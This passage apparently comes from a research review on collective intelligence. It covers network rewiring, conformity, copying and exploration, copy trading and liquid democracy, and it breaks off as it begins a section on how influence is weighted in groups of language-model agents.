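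The model had no deliberately placed hubs or stubborn agents, but random ties still make influence somewhat unequal. In a large group where everyone repeatedly averages the opinions of five randomly chosen sources, some people attract more followers by chance. A short calculation shows that the consensus is only as accurate as a plain average of the initial opinions of about 80 per cent of members. With two sources each, the figure is 50 per cent.

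The case for echo chambers depends on narrow conditions. Oh and colleagues assume that initial errors are independent and cancel out, so the initial average is already very good and communication can only make it worse. Someone also has to combine opinions from all the chambers, because a person inside one hears only its local consensus, which may be far from the truth.

A platform that controls who sees whose estimates could rewire the network more deliberately. Burton and colleagues (2024) designed three algorithms for this and tested them in simulated groups of 16 agents. The agents estimated the probability that a statement was true and revised their estimates over four rounds.

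The "mean-extreme" algorithm gives extra influence to the most extreme agent on the side the group already leans towards. If the average probability is 0.35, the three agents with the highest estimates follow the agent with the lowest. Suppose those three are at 0.8, the lowest agent is at 0.05, and each of the three moves about a quarter of the way towards 0.05. The group's average then falls from 0.35 to about 0.31. This makes the average more accurate only if the statement is false, so the algorithm reinforces the group's existing lean whether it is right or wrong.

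The "polarize" algorithm protects diversity by stopping the agents with the highest and lowest estimates from hearing anyone and giving each of them two followers from the middle of the group. The "scheduling" algorithm ignores estimates and pairs agents so that nobody meets the same partner twice. An agent can hold information from two people after the first round, then four, eight and finally all 16. If both partners in each pair moved exactly halfway, everyone would end with the plain average of the group. People usually move less than that, so their own views would keep extra weight.

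The effects of rewiring depend on the group's initial estimates, so a platform would need to know something about the task before choosing an algorithm.

### Changing how easily members give way

Networks can be hard to change, especially in a committee that sits around one table. It may be easier to change how readily each person gives way. Buechel, Hellmann and Kloessner (2014) showed in a model that a member's influence on the group's long-run opinion rises with her centrality and falls with her tendency to conform. For any network, they worked out which members should conform more to make the group wiser.

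Tian, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds*, take this further by allowing for biased estimates. In their model, a member never entirely abandons her initial estimate unless she is completely open to influence. Her estimate in the next round is

yᵢ(k + 1) = aᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ(k) + (1 − aᵢ) yᵢ(0),

where Wᵢⱼ is the attention she gives to member j, and aᵢ is her susceptibility, from 0 if she ignores everyone to 1 if she keeps no special attachment to her first view. Tian and colleagues prove that if a chain of attention connects every member to every other, the right susceptibilities can produce any division of influence. A star can therefore behave like an equal network, and an equal network can follow a single person.

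The best division of influence depends on the direction of members' biases. If everyone tends to guess too high, the group's bias is smallest when all the influence goes to whoever overestimates least. If some tend to guess too high and others too low, their biases can cancel. For example, if one person tends to guess 8 too high and another 4 too low, their biases cancel when the first has a third of the influence and the second has two thirds. The best division may therefore give considerable influence to someone with a large bias, if it runs opposite to the others' biases.

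The method requires knowing each member's bias, which Tian and colleagues suggest measuring on earlier questions with known answers. Reducing bias alone can also make the group's estimate less accurate. Suppose eleven members tend to guess 3 too high and a twelfth 2 too high, and each also has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. Giving all the influence to the twelfth lowers the group's bias from 2.9 to 2, but it nearly triples the expected squared error, from 10.6 to 29, because her random error is no longer averaged with the others'. Tian and colleagues prioritise bias because a group with little random error can still settle firmly on a wrong answer, but their method can also be extended to minimise the total squared error.

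## What is lost when followers stop searching for themselves?

When followers stop searching for themselves, a group may settle on its leader's solution before anyone finds a better one. It may also end up with less information, because members wait for others to gather it. Neither loss shows up in a single round of estimates, because each member's information is fixed in advance. The losses matter when a group has to keep searching, as a company does when it develops a product.

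### Landscapes with one peak or many

Researchers often picture such problems as a landscape. Each possible solution is a place on a map, its height is how well the solution works, and a searcher takes small steps uphill. Every uphill path leads to the best solution if there is only one peak, but when there are many, a searcher can get stuck on a minor peak, where every small step leads down.

Suppose a baker rates her soda bread, which has a short rest, at 60. If she replaces the soda with yeast, the rating falls to 30. If she keeps the soda but rests the dough for hours, it falls to 40. If she makes both changes, it rises to 90. If she changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements, she will keep making soda bread, and so will anyone who copies her and searches the same way.

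Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated groups of 100 agents on simple and complex landscapes. Each solution was a string of 15 ones and zeros, which allows 32,768 possibilities. Each digit added to the payoff separately on the simple landscape, while on the complex ones its contribution depended on several other digits. In each of 200 steps, an agent looked at the solutions of three or nine random contacts and picked either the best or the most common. If that solution was better than its own, the agent adopted it. Otherwise, the agent tried changing one digit of its own solution and kept the change if it helped.

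On the simple landscape, every group found the best solution, and those that copied the best member found it first. On complex landscapes, the groups that copied the best member led early but soon converged on one mediocre solution. Groups that copied the majority of three contacts did best in the long run.

The difference comes largely from how fast a solution spreads. If a tenth of the group holds the best solution so far, an agent that copies the best of three contacts has a 27 per cent chance of seeing it. An agent that copies the majority needs at least two of the three to hold it, which happens 3 per cent of the time. Majority copiers therefore spend longer searching for themselves, and good solutions can still spread, though slowly.

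Agents that copied the best member did better in networks where information travelled slowly, while agents that copied the majority did better where it travelled fast. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. In David Lazer and Allan Friedman's simulation, agents copied the best member, and slow networks did better. In Winter Mason and Duncan Watts's experiment, fast networks did better, and participants were much more likely to copy a solution that several of their contacts shared.

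None of Barkoczi and Galesic's networks had a hub, because all agents in a given network had the same number of contacts. The agents converged because they agreed on whom to copy. The scoring also exaggerated the gap between good solutions and the best one. The researchers raised payoffs to the eighth power, so a solution 90 per cent as good as the best scored only 0.43 out of 1.

*Imitative learning as a connector of collective brains* (2014) reports simulations in which groups that imitated a leading agent could, beyond a certain size, do much worse than agents searching independently, because many agents followed a bad leader. Reducing the number of ties between agents limited the damage somewhat.

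### Keeping parts of a group separate

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, found a similar effect in people. They asked 144 students, in groups of six, to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by combining three ingredients at a time. Some combinations unlocked new ingredients along two separate lines of discovery, A and B. To progress beyond the third discovery on either line, players had to combine it with the third discovery on the other.

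In fully connected groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies after each of 72 trials. The other groups were split into three pairs, and for the first 36 trials players saw only their partner's remedies. After that, individual players took turns visiting other pairs for three trials at a time.

None of the 12 fully connected groups completed both lines. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups did, and all seven went on to combine them. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 200. The fully connected groups did better at first, but on average they found their best remedy after only 35 trials. By then, the line they had chosen scored much higher than the early steps of the other, so players had little reason to start again.

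Separation did not guarantee variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all the pairs happened to follow the same line. The task also rewarded separation more than many real problems would, because the best remedies required both lines and players could copy a recipe perfectly. Derex and Boyd point out that small, isolated groups outside the laboratory may lose skills and innovate more slowly. In *Divide and conquer* (2018), Derex, Perreault and Boyd conclude that an intermediate level of separation works best.

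### Copying a solution or asking for help

People can use their contacts for more than copying. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, simulated groups of 16 agents whose different skills let them see different possible improvements. A copying agent switched to its best contact's solution if that was better than anything it could see for itself. A collaborating agent kept its own solution but learned which improvements its contacts could see from there. In the bread example, a friend who knew about yeast might suggest changing both things at once.

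On complex landscapes, the best solution in a group that only copied was worse than the best one found by the same number of agents working alone. But copying raised the average member's performance, because good solutions spread. Which measure matters depends on the task. An engineering team may need only one working design, while a bee colony needs most of its foragers to find food.

Agents that only copied did better when connected in a line than when everyone was connected, while the reverse was true of agents that only collaborated. Groups could get the benefits of both by collaborating first and copying later. Fully connected groups beat those in a line on both measures if they spent at least one of ten rounds collaborating before copying. Following a high performer therefore does a group less harm once it has finished exploring. This may be harder for real groups, since collaboration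 in the main model takes no extra time and contacts always give accurate advice.

### When a hub helps a group change its mind

Centralisation can also help a group abandon a bad solution. In *The Benefits of Network Centralization for Collective Intelligence in Exploration/Exploitation Problems*, Shore, Bernstein and Jang (2019) gave 1,620 people a 15-minute murder mystery to solve in groups of nine. Participants could search for clues, share them with contacts, and see their contacts' current answers. Early clues pointed to an innocent suspect. After five minutes, new clues made it possible to identify the murderer, and after ten, a message to everyone ruled out the innocent suspect.

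The researchers compared seven network structures. They ran 30 groups in each of six and built the seventh, which had no ties, by sampling people who had received nothing from others.

| Structure | Mean number correct (of nine) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Star with one hub | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Core of three, two-way ties | 4.4 | 4 |
| Core that mostly receives information | 4.0 | 4 |
| Everyone connected | 3.5 | 1 |
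| Three clusters of three | 3.2 | 3 |
| No ties | 3.2 | 3 |
| Core that mostly sends information | 3.1 | 2.5 |

The star's higher average is statistically clear against the clusters and the unconnected groups, but only marginally significant against the fully connected groups (p between 0.05 and 0.1). There is stronger evidence that the star prevented very bad results. In at least half of the fully connected groups, at most one person ended up with the right answer.

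Shore and colleagues attribute the result to the separation of the star's outer members, who could each see only the hub's answer. They matched it only about 55 per cent of the time, whereas people in other positions whose eight contacts all agreed matched them at least 85 per cent of the time. Some outer members of the star therefore changed their minds when new clues arrived, and the hub could see that they had. The hub was typically the third person in the group to settle on the right answer. After the hub switched, 64 per cent of the outer members who were still wrong switched to it too, compared with 29 per cent when the hub had not yet switched.

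Those percentages alone don't prove that the hub caused the others to switch, since an easier clue trail could have helped everyone. The one-way structures are better evidence because the researchers assigned them at random. When the core mostly sent information and received little, its members were right 32 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the hub of a star.

This fits with Derex and Boyd's results. A star of nine people has 8 ties, while a fully connected group of nine has 36, so the star also keeps most members apart. Its hub spreads discoveries as the visitors did. The clusters of three did no better than people with no ties, so having few ties was not enough. The hub helped because outer members kept searching and the hub paid attention to them.

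Networks that people build by choosing whom to follow may lack that second feature. In the scatter-plot game, the most popular member could see at most three people, however many followed her. Those networks still adjusted when information quality changed, but their members received scores that helped them find the newly accurate people. Shore and colleagues also chose their hubs at random. A hub who had earned the position might be more attached to her own ideas, and her followers might hesitate to contradict her.

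### Free riding on other people's information

In the murder mystery, everyone had a reason to keep searching. But one person's information often gives everyone else less reason to gather more. Economists call it free riding when people benefit from others' effort without contributing their own.

Suppose each observation of some quantity has an error variance of 100 and costs one point of effort. A person who wants to minimise the sum of her expected squared error and her effort will choose the number of observations, n, that minimises

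100/n + n.

The best choice is ten observations, which gives a squared error of 10. If twelve people do this separately, they make 120 observations, and the mean of their estimates has a squared error of about 0.8.

Now suppose one of them shares her ten observations with the other eleven before they start. For each of them, one more observation would reduce the squared error from 10 to 9.1, a gain of only 0.9 for a full point of effort, so they make none. Each follower is exactly as accurate as before and has saved ten points of effort. But the group's estimate now uses ten observations instead of 120, and its squared error is twelve times as large.

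### Rogers' paradox

Copying can also fail to improve the average member's results. In Alan Rogers's 1988 model, copying spreads because it benefits those who copy, yet the population ends up no better off than if nobody had copied, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

In a simple version, individual learners always find the right behaviour, which is worth 1, at a cost of 0.3. Copiers pay nothing and imitate a random member of the previous generation. The environment has a 10 per cent chance of changing between generations, which makes all earlier behaviour wrong. If a share q of the population copies, the long-run probability A that a copier is right satisfies

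A = 0.9[(1 − q) + qA].

| Share who copy | Copiers who are right | Whole population who are right | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| 25% | 87% | 97% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 82% | 91% | 0.76 |
| 74% | 70% | 78% | 0.70 |
| 90% | 47% | 53% | 0.50 |

Learners always have a payoff of 0.70, and copiers do better than that until they make up 74 per cent of the population. At that point everyone's payoff is 0.70 again, but the share who are right has fallen from 100 to 78 per cent. The population would do best if about half of its members copied, but each learner could then gain by switching to copying.

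The result depends on people being either pure learners or pure copiers. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* presents the paradox as an example of what can go wrong when simulated agents are too simple. According to *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, copying raises a population's average success only if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. One way to do this is "critical social learning", in which people copy first and investigate for themselves if the result is unsatisfactory. If everyone in the example did this and noticed failures at once, they would need to learn for themselves only after a change, and the average payoff would rise to 0.97. Barkoczi and Galesic's agents followed a rule of this kind, checking whether a copied solution was better than their own.

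### How many followers can a group afford?

Followers who can't check what they copy may do more harm. Yang, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical system model predicts when social learners impair collective performance*, modelled a large group that chooses between two options. Individual learners evaluate the options themselves, and a share m of them prefer the better one. Social learners respond only to popularity. If they make up a share s of the group, the share x that favours the better option settles where

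x = (1 − s)m + s·f(x),

and f(x) is the probability that a social learner chooses an option with popularity x.

If social learners copy in proportion to popularity, f(x) = x and the group settles at m, however many followers it has. If they favour the majority more than proportionally, a moderate number of followers helps. Suppose each follower adopts the majority view of three random people, so that f(x) = 3x² − 2x³, and 60 per cent of individual learners prefer the better option. When half the group are followers, 68 per cent of the group end up favouring that option.

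Above a critical share of followers, about 78 per cent in this example, however, the group can settle on either option. With 90 per cent followers, the share that favours the better option ends up at either 95 or 7 per cent, depending on early opinions and chance. A group above the threshold may also stick with an option after it has become the worse one. When the two options are equally good, the threshold is 1/f′(0.5), or two thirds for this rule.

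Copying the majority of three agents was the best rule on Barkoczi and Galesic's complex landscapes, but their agents adopted a solution only if it was better than their own. Yang and colleagues' social learners accept the majority view without checking it. They also ignore others' past accuracy, so the model describes followers of the crowd better than followers of high performers.

*Symmetric conformity functions make decision-making processes independent of the distribution of learning* (2023) proves that, if social learners treat the two options alike, only the average amount of individual learning affects where the group settles. A group whose members each investigate a fifth of the time and otherwise follow others settles in the same place as one in which a fifth of the members always investigate and the rest always follow.

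Having fewer ties in a network does not fully make up for a loss of individual learning. In *Collective Behavior Emerging from Social Learning Strategies and Network Structures*, Xi and Toyokawa simulated agents who chose repeatedly between two options and learned from their own rewards and from others' choices. Dense ties and strong conformity made groups more likely to get stuck on one option, sometimes the worse one. Sparse ties reduced this risk only if agents kept exploring and did not rely too heavily on others.

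### When people keep information to themselves

Even people who gather information may not pass it on. *Optimal network structure for collective performance with strategic information sharing* (Wang, Civilini and colleagues, 2026) models people who guess the mix of coloured balls in a box. Each person draws s balls and either shows them to every contact, at a cost of c per contact, or withholds them. Everyone earns a reward of R divided by their expected squared error. People occasionally copy a contact's decision to share or withhold, and are more likely to copy contacts who earn more.

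If everyone shares, more ties always help, because a person with k contacts sees k + 1 people's draws. But more ties also make sharing more burdensome, so fewer people do it. Among the 21 possible networks of five people, the fully connected one was the most accurate when everyone shared, and a line produced the most sharing. With the researchers' main settings, a ring gave the lowest average error when sharing was voluntary.

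In very large groups where everyone has the same number of contacts, the best number is approximately

k* = √(Rs / (c(1 − Σp²)) + 1) − 1,

where Σp² is the sum of the squared shares of each colour. With one draw each and two equally common colours, four contacts are best if R is 12 times c, and eight if it is 40 times c. The formula assumes that earnings have only a weak effect on whom people imitate.

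The model also suggests a drawback to concentrating information in hubs. If everyone shares, giving the best-connected members the most draws helps, because their information reaches the most people. But when sharing was voluntary, this was the worst of the three allocations Wang and colleagues tried, because sharing reduced a hub's payoff for each of its many contacts. For some levels of reward, groups did best when the least connected members had the most draws.

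That conclusion depends on how sharing works. An analyst who publishes a forecast online does about the same amount of work whether ten people read it or ten thousand. Followers may also give an expert respect and help in return, as Henrich and Gil-White propose in their theory of prestige. The problem is more serious for an engineer who has to answer each colleague's questions separately.

### Why the rewiring experiment found no such loss

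Almaatouq and colleagues found no significant drop in the quality of initial estimates when people could choose whom to follow. This is some evidence against the worry that followers become careless. But participants had little opportunity to free ride on others' information. Everyone received a free plot, looking at it took little effort, and every round required an initial estimate. Participants were also paid for accuracy, and 20 rounds left little time for habits or skills to decline.

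Ito and colleagues' model rules out this loss because its agents always form their own view and their ability never changes. In a company, someone who relies on a trusted colleague's forecasts may stop reading the underlying reports, and after a few years may no longer be able to tell whether the colleague is right. An experiment could test for free riding by letting participants spend part of their earnings on clearer plots. If people who could follow a high performer bought fewer of these plots than people in static networks did, the quality of initial estimates would fall even though nobody had become less capable.

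## What happens in markets and votes where people copy or delegate?

People who copy traders or delegate their votes often end up relying on a few leaders, and it is doubtful whether they gain from it. Copiers made a small profit in one study of a trading platform and lost money in another, and experiments have not shown that delegation beats a simple majority vote. Influence is easier to trace here than in the scatter-plot game because a copier's money or a delegator's vote goes wherever the leader's goes, while following someone in the game only meant seeing their estimates.

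### Copying other traders

eToro is an online broker whose customers can see one another's trades, past returns and follower counts. They can copy a single trade, or they can "mirror" another trader, in which case the software repeats all of that trader's later trades with their money. Pan, Altshuler and Pentland (2012), in *Decoding Social Influence and the Wisdom of the Crowd*, analysed 5.8 million trades from August 2010 to January 2012, most of them bets on the exchange rate between the euro and the dollar.

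Only 16 per cent of customers made a profit, and the average trade lost 2.8 per cent of its value. But mirrored trades, which were nearly half of the total, earned a small profit on average. To see how well customers chose their leaders, Pan and colleagues compared the returns from mirroring the traders with the best results so far and from mirroring those with the most followers. The two strategies earned about the same with the top five or ten traders, but with the top 50, only the strategy based on results still made a reliable profit. Below the very top, popularity had little to do with returns, much as download counts were a poor guide to the quality of most songs.

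Later data are less encouraging. *When Influence Misleads* (Joseph, Riedl and colleagues, 2025) covers 164,634 eToro traders between April and October 2013, of whom 73 per cent mirrored someone. These traders lost an average of 0.11 per cent per trade, while those who never mirrored anyone roughly broke even. The mirrorers lost an average of 0.61 per cent on mirrored trades and 0.07 per cent on their own. The two studies are hard to compare directly because Pan and colleagues averaged over trades in one pair of currencies, whereas Joseph and colleagues first averaged each trader's results, which gave very active traders less weight.

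Joseph and colleagues also estimated what led customers to choose one trader over another. On a common scale, popularity predicted the choice about 46 times as strongly as the return over the previous 30 days. This probably overstates how much customers cared about popularity, because the site displayed its top-ranked traders prominently and the comparison was with randomly chosen traders, many of whom customers may never have seen. Still, follower counts were only weakly correlated with recent returns (0.11 on average), so a trader whose results got worse could keep her followers.

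eToro customers who often changed whom they copied did better than those who rarely did. They may have copied traders during short spells of success, or they may have paid more attention to the market. In Joseph and colleagues' simulation of eToro, everyone earns more when people choose whom to copy by performance instead of popularity. But the simulation assumes that good spells last long enough to exploit, while the researchers found that past returns on eToro did not predict later ones.

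Copying is also highly centralised. Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2018), in *Copy Trading*, collected data from four platforms in May 2018. On eToro, only 1.25 per cent of the 193,701 ranked traders had any copiers. The top 5 per cent of traders with copiers, about 120 people, accounted for 93 per cent of all copying.

### Does copying make traders overreact?

On eToro, people who copied single trades took more one-sided positions than people who traded alone. The share of independent trades that bet on a rising euro was fairly stable from day to day, while the same share among copied trades had five times the variance. When independent traders leaned one way, copied trades leaned further the same way. Pan and colleagues suggest that if 60 per cent of people would bet against the euro on their own, seeing others' trades would raise that to 80 per cent, though their own model of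 influence implies only about 64 per cent.

They also found that when copied trades leaned heavily towards a rising euro, the euro tended to fall the next day relative to its recent average. They interpret this as social influence causing the market to overreact. The correlation was modest (−0.35) and only weakly significant, even after the researchers tried several time windows. eToro's customers traded only about $47 million over the whole period, far too little to move the euro even with borrowed money. The customers more likely copied trades after a price had already moved, shortly before it moved back.

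### Why recent returns favour risk and luck

A ranking by recent returns rewards three things at once. Write trader i's return over a month as

rᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢzᵢ,

where μᵢ is her skill, σᵢ is how much risk she takes, and zᵢ is her luck that month. A very high return suggests that all three were high. Her skill and her appetite for risk may last into the next month, but her luck will not.

Suppose 100 traders have no skill. Half are cautious, with monthly returns that typically vary by 2 per cent, and half are bold, with returns that vary by 10 per cent. In a typical month, the best bold trader will gain about 22 per cent and the best cautious trader will gain between 4 and 5 per cent. Nearly everyone at the top and bottom of the ranking will therefore be bold. Someone who copies the leader can expect to gain nothing on average, and their returns will swing five times as much as a cautious trader's.

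Ranking traders by their Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its variability, removes the advantage of taking risks. Hull and Qi report in *The Impact of Finfluencers on Retail Investment* that investors in four Nordic countries tended to follow people with high Sharpe ratios. But a high Sharpe ratio over a short period can still be due to luck.

### An experiment with a list of winners

Apesteguia and colleagues tested the effect of such rankings on 176 students in Heidelberg. Each student chose one of four assets. One paid a fixed 100. The other three started at 100 and rose or fell for up to 40 periods, and the student could sell at any time. The riskiest asset rose by 10 per cent or fell by 3 per cent in each period, with a 4 per cent chance of crashing permanently to 50.

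A student who held this asset to the end had a one in five chance of avoiding a crash. The asset's expected final price was about 118, lower than the other two risky assets' (122 and 127), but if it did not crash, its price would average almost 400. The most successful students were therefore likely to be lucky holders of an asset that was a poor choice for almost everyone. In an earlier choice between lotteries, only 3 of the 176 students had shown enough taste for risk to justify holding it.

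All students then chose again. Some first saw a list of 80 earlier participants' results, ranked by profit, and some of those students could also copy a person on the list.

| Second choice | Students | Chose the riskiest asset |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 80 | 32% |
| Ranked list | 48 | 48% |
| Ranked list and option to copy | 48 | 65% |

The last figure includes students who copied someone who had previously chosen the riskiest asset. In that group, 12 of the 17 students who copied picked the top earner. More cautious students were more likely to copy, though this was only weakly significant in the fuller analyses. They may have thought a proven winner was a safe choice.

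The list alone clearly increased risk-taking. The evidence that the option to copy increased it further is weaker, because the 17-percentage-point gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −3 to 36. Everyone saw the same list, so the results depend partly on who happened to top it. The group that could copy earned the most because the top earner switched to a safer asset and did well. That was also luck, since the copiers could not have known about the switch.

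### Nine voters and one expert

Delegating a vote resembles mirroring a trader. In liquid democracy, everyone may vote on each question or pass their vote to someone else, who may pass it on again. In *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022) trace the idea to an 1884 proposal by Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll. Supporters hope liquid democracy will give more weight to people who know more about each question.

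Delegating to a better performer can make a group less accurate. If nine people vote independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 73 per cent of the time. If they all delegate to someone who is right 70 per cent of the time, the group is right only 70 per cent of the time.

But a little delegation can help. The table shows what happens if the expert is one of the nine and the other eight are each right 60 per cent of the time.

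| Voters who delegate to the expert | Expert's votes | Chance that the group is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 75.7% |
| 1 | 2 | 75.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 74.1% |
| 3 | 4 | 71.6% |
| 4 or more | 5 to 9 | 70.0% |

With five votes, the expert decides the outcome alone. The best weight for a voter who is right with probability p is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), because each independent vote for an option multiplies the odds that it is correct by p/(1 − p). The expert should therefore have about 2.1 times the weight of each other voter.

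The majority's advantage depends on the voters judging independently. Suppose the original nine voters all rely on the same source for a quarter of the questions, so that on those questions they are all right or all wrong together. Their majority is then right 70 per cent of the time, no better than the expert.

### What local rules cannot guarantee

In 2018 Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia examined whether voters could delegate safely when each sees only her own neighbours in a social network. *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) describes the two tests Kahng and colleagues used. A delegation rule has "positive gain" if it makes the correct decision more likely in at least some electorates. It does "no harm" if any loss compared with direct voting shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. Kahng and colleagues proved that no local rule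 passes both tests, even if people delegate only to others who are more competent than they are.

Suppose 1,000 people in a star network are each right 60 per cent of the time and know only the hub, who is right 70 per cent of the time. A direct vote would almost certainly be correct, but if everyone delegates to the hub, the group will be wrong 30 per cent of the time. Each voter sees one better-informed neighbour, just as she might in a network where delegating would help, and can't see that 999 other people have the same neighbour. A rule based only on what she can see must therefore either allow delegation here or forbid it in networks where it would help.

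The theorem covers the worst networks and does not show how often they occur. It also assumes that people vote independently. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026) adapts both tests to voters whose errors are correlated.

### When power stays spread out

Halpern and colleagues replied with a model in which voters may delegate to anyone. A voter of competence p delegates with probability q(p), and chooses each possible delegate with a probability that may depend on both people's competence. Delegation then does no harm if two conditions hold as the electorate grows:

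- The largest number of votes held by one person becomes a vanishing share of the total.
- Delegation raises the average competence behind each vote by at least some fixed amount.

The first condition is the same as Golub and Jackson's requirement that the largest influence weight shrink to zero. It keeps the share of correct votes close to its expected value, and the second condition makes that expected value higher than under direct voting.

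Both conditions hold in three versions of the model. In one, less competent people are more likely to delegate but choose their delegates at random. In another, everyone is equally likely to delegate, and more competent people are somewhat more likely to be chosen. In these two versions, the largest number of votes any one person holds grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the size of the electorate.

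In the third version, people delegate only to a random person more competent than themselves. Votes then accumulate with the most competent people by a process like preferential attachment. If a share d of n people delegate, the most competent person holds on average about n^d/Γ(1 + d) votes, where Γ is the gamma function and the divisor is close to 1. Among 1,000 voters, that is about 36 votes if half of them delegate, but about 520 if 90 per cent do. Even in an electorate of a million, she would hold about a quarter of the votes if 90 per cent delegated. Her share approaches zero as the electorate grows, but a guarantee about very large electorates may be of little use to a real one in which most people delegate.

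### Delegating to people one knows

Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*, tested the model with 168 people in six groups of 14 to 50, whose members already knew one another. For each topic, such as identifying landmarks or predicting football results, participants decided before seeing the eight questions whether to answer them or name someone to answer for them. Later they answered the questions they had delegated, so the researchers could compare direct and delegated voting.

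People delegated on 505 of 1,096 occasions. Less competent people delegated more often, with the estimated probability falling from about 57 per cent at a competence of 0.5 to 35 per cent at 0.9. More competent people were also more likely to receive votes. Both tendencies were modest, but they fit the versions of the model in which power stays spread out.

Votes usually did not concentrate on one person, though in one case a single participant received more than half of them. Berinsky and colleagues observed that the number of people who controlled half the votes was roughly the square root of the group's size. In a group of 50, that would be about seven people, compared with 25 under direct voting.

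The researchers conclude that liquid democracy was more likely to find the right answer overall, but Mooers and colleagues point out that the improvement was not statistically significant. Participants also had no money at stake, so some may have delegated just to skip a topic.

### Delegating too much

Mooers and colleagues studied a setting that should favour delegation, because everyone knows who the experts are. They proved that in any group of limited size with at least two non-experts, some delegation can improve on having everyone vote, provided that some non-experts may be little better than a coin toss. But the best amount of delegation is small. Suppose a group of five has one expert, who is right 70 per cent of the time, and four non-experts, whose accuracies are drawn uniformly from 50 to 70 per cent. The group is right 71.7 per cent of the time if everyone votes, 73.1 per cent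 if only those with accuracies below 54.3 per cent delegate, and 70 per cent if all the non-experts delegate.

In the first experiment, 300 people voted in groups of five or fifteen on which of two boxes held a prize. Each received a hint and knew how reliable it was. They delegated their votes 2 to 3.5 times as often as they should have. When they could abstain instead of delegating, they abstained about as often as they should have.

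The effects on accuracy were small and not statistically significant. Mooers and colleagues therefore sampled repeatedly from their data to simulate many more experiments, and looked only at decisions where the voting rules disagreed. Majority voting was right more often than delegation in about 70 per cent of these simulated experiments. In groups of five, the most common margin was about 54 correct decisions to 46.

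The second experiment tested 550 people, in groups of 5, 15 or 125, who did not know exactly how accurate they or the experts were. They watched moving dots for one second and judged which way some of the dots were drifting. The experts were those with the best recent results. On the easier version of the task, the experts were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for everyone else, but participants believed the experts were right 71 per cent of the time. Delegation again did worse than majority voting, most clearly in groups of 15 and 125.

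People may delegate too much because they compare themselves only with the expert and overlook what other voters will do. In groups of five in the first experiment, people whose accuracy was at least 65 per cent still delegated 37 per cent of the time, but abstained only 9 per cent of the time. Abstaining also increases the experts' influence, but it shares the extra weight among everyone who votes instead of giving it all to one person.

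Abstention has a drawback when people vote on what they want instead of on what is true. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) uses data from a vote on local projects in Aarau, Switzerland, to simulate half the voters staying away. A free clothes exchange and a boule project, which drew 64 per cent of their support from the absent half, would lose their funding. Delegating to someone with similar tastes might have protected those voters' interests.

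### Would a cap on delegated votes help?

Concentrated voting power has worried organisations that use delegation. The German Pirate Party adopted software called LiquidFeedback in 2010, and a linguistics professor received so many delegations that *Der Spiegel*, quoted by Berinsky and colleagues, wrote that his "vote was like a decree". This doesn't show that he changed many of the party's decisions or made them worse, because a powerful delegate makes no difference when most other voters agree with him. PolicyEd describes similar worries about "superdelegates" in blockchain organisations, some of which control billions of dollars.

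The most direct remedy is to cap the number of votes one person may hold. Kahng and colleagues proved that delegation can pass both of their tests if the cap grows more slowly than √(log n), where n is the number of voters. √(ln n) rises very slowly, from 2.6 for a thousand voters to 4.6 for a billion. The theorem doesn't give the best cap for a particular group, but it suggests that a cap guaranteed to work would have to stay very low even in a large country.

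Whether a low cap helps depends on how good the other voters are. In the group of nine with one expert, a cap of two votes per person would keep the group's accuracy at 75.9 per cent, rather than letting it fall to 70 per cent if everyone delegated to her. But if the expert were right 90 per cent of the time and the other eight only 45 per cent, perhaps because the question is misleading, the group could be right 90 per cent of the time by delegating every vote to her. A cap of two votes would let only one person do so, and the group would be right 63 per cent of the time if the other seven cast their own votes.

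A cap also does not stop people from delegating too much. Suppose everyone in a group of fifteen delegated to three experts who were each right 70 per cent of the time, and each expert held five votes. Even with the votes divided equally, the group would have only three independent opinions, and it would be right 78 per cent of the time. If all fifteen voted, with accuracies like those in the first experiment by Mooers and colleagues, the group would be right 83 per cent of the time.

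Caps are also easy to get around. A leader limited to ten votes could ask nine allies to collect ten each and vote as she does. She would then control a hundred votes, though the software would show ten delegates of equal weight. Enforcing a cap also requires tracking delegations through every intermediary, and if those records are public, powerful people can pressure those who withhold their votes.

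A gentler method is to ask each voter for two acceptable delegates and let the software choose between them to keep votes spread out. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) analyses this in a model where popular delegates attract more votes. The largest number of votes held by one person grows at least as fast as a power of the number of voters when each voter names one delegate, but no faster than the logarithm of the logarithm of that number when each names two. The method doesn't force anyone to vote for themselves or accept a delegate they didn't name, but it works only if voters can name a second person they trust.

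## Do groups of AI agents give their best members more influence?

Groups of AI agents tend to answer more accurately when their better members have more influence, but there is little sign that groups give these members more influence on their own. These agents are programs built on large language models, and they can read one another's answers and revise their own. Developers combine them in teams hoping that one agent will catch another's mistakes. Researchers can set an agent's influence directly by giving it a higher status or controlling which agents read its messages, which is much harder to do with people.

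### Influence that the experimenter assigns

Das and Roy (2026), in *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?*, built groups of four agents from freely downloadable Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi models. They measured each agent's competence by its accuracy when working alone. The agents then exchanged answers for three rounds. In some groups they gave the more competent agents more influence, in others they assigned influence without regard to competence, and in others they gave the least competent agents the most influence.

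They summarise each arrangement by the rank correlation between influence and competence, which is 1 if both put the agents in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. For example, if the best two of four agents swap places in the influence ranking, and the worst two do too, the usual (Spearman) rank correlation is 0.6. The table shows the change in the agents' accuracy, in percentage points, from before they communicated to after.

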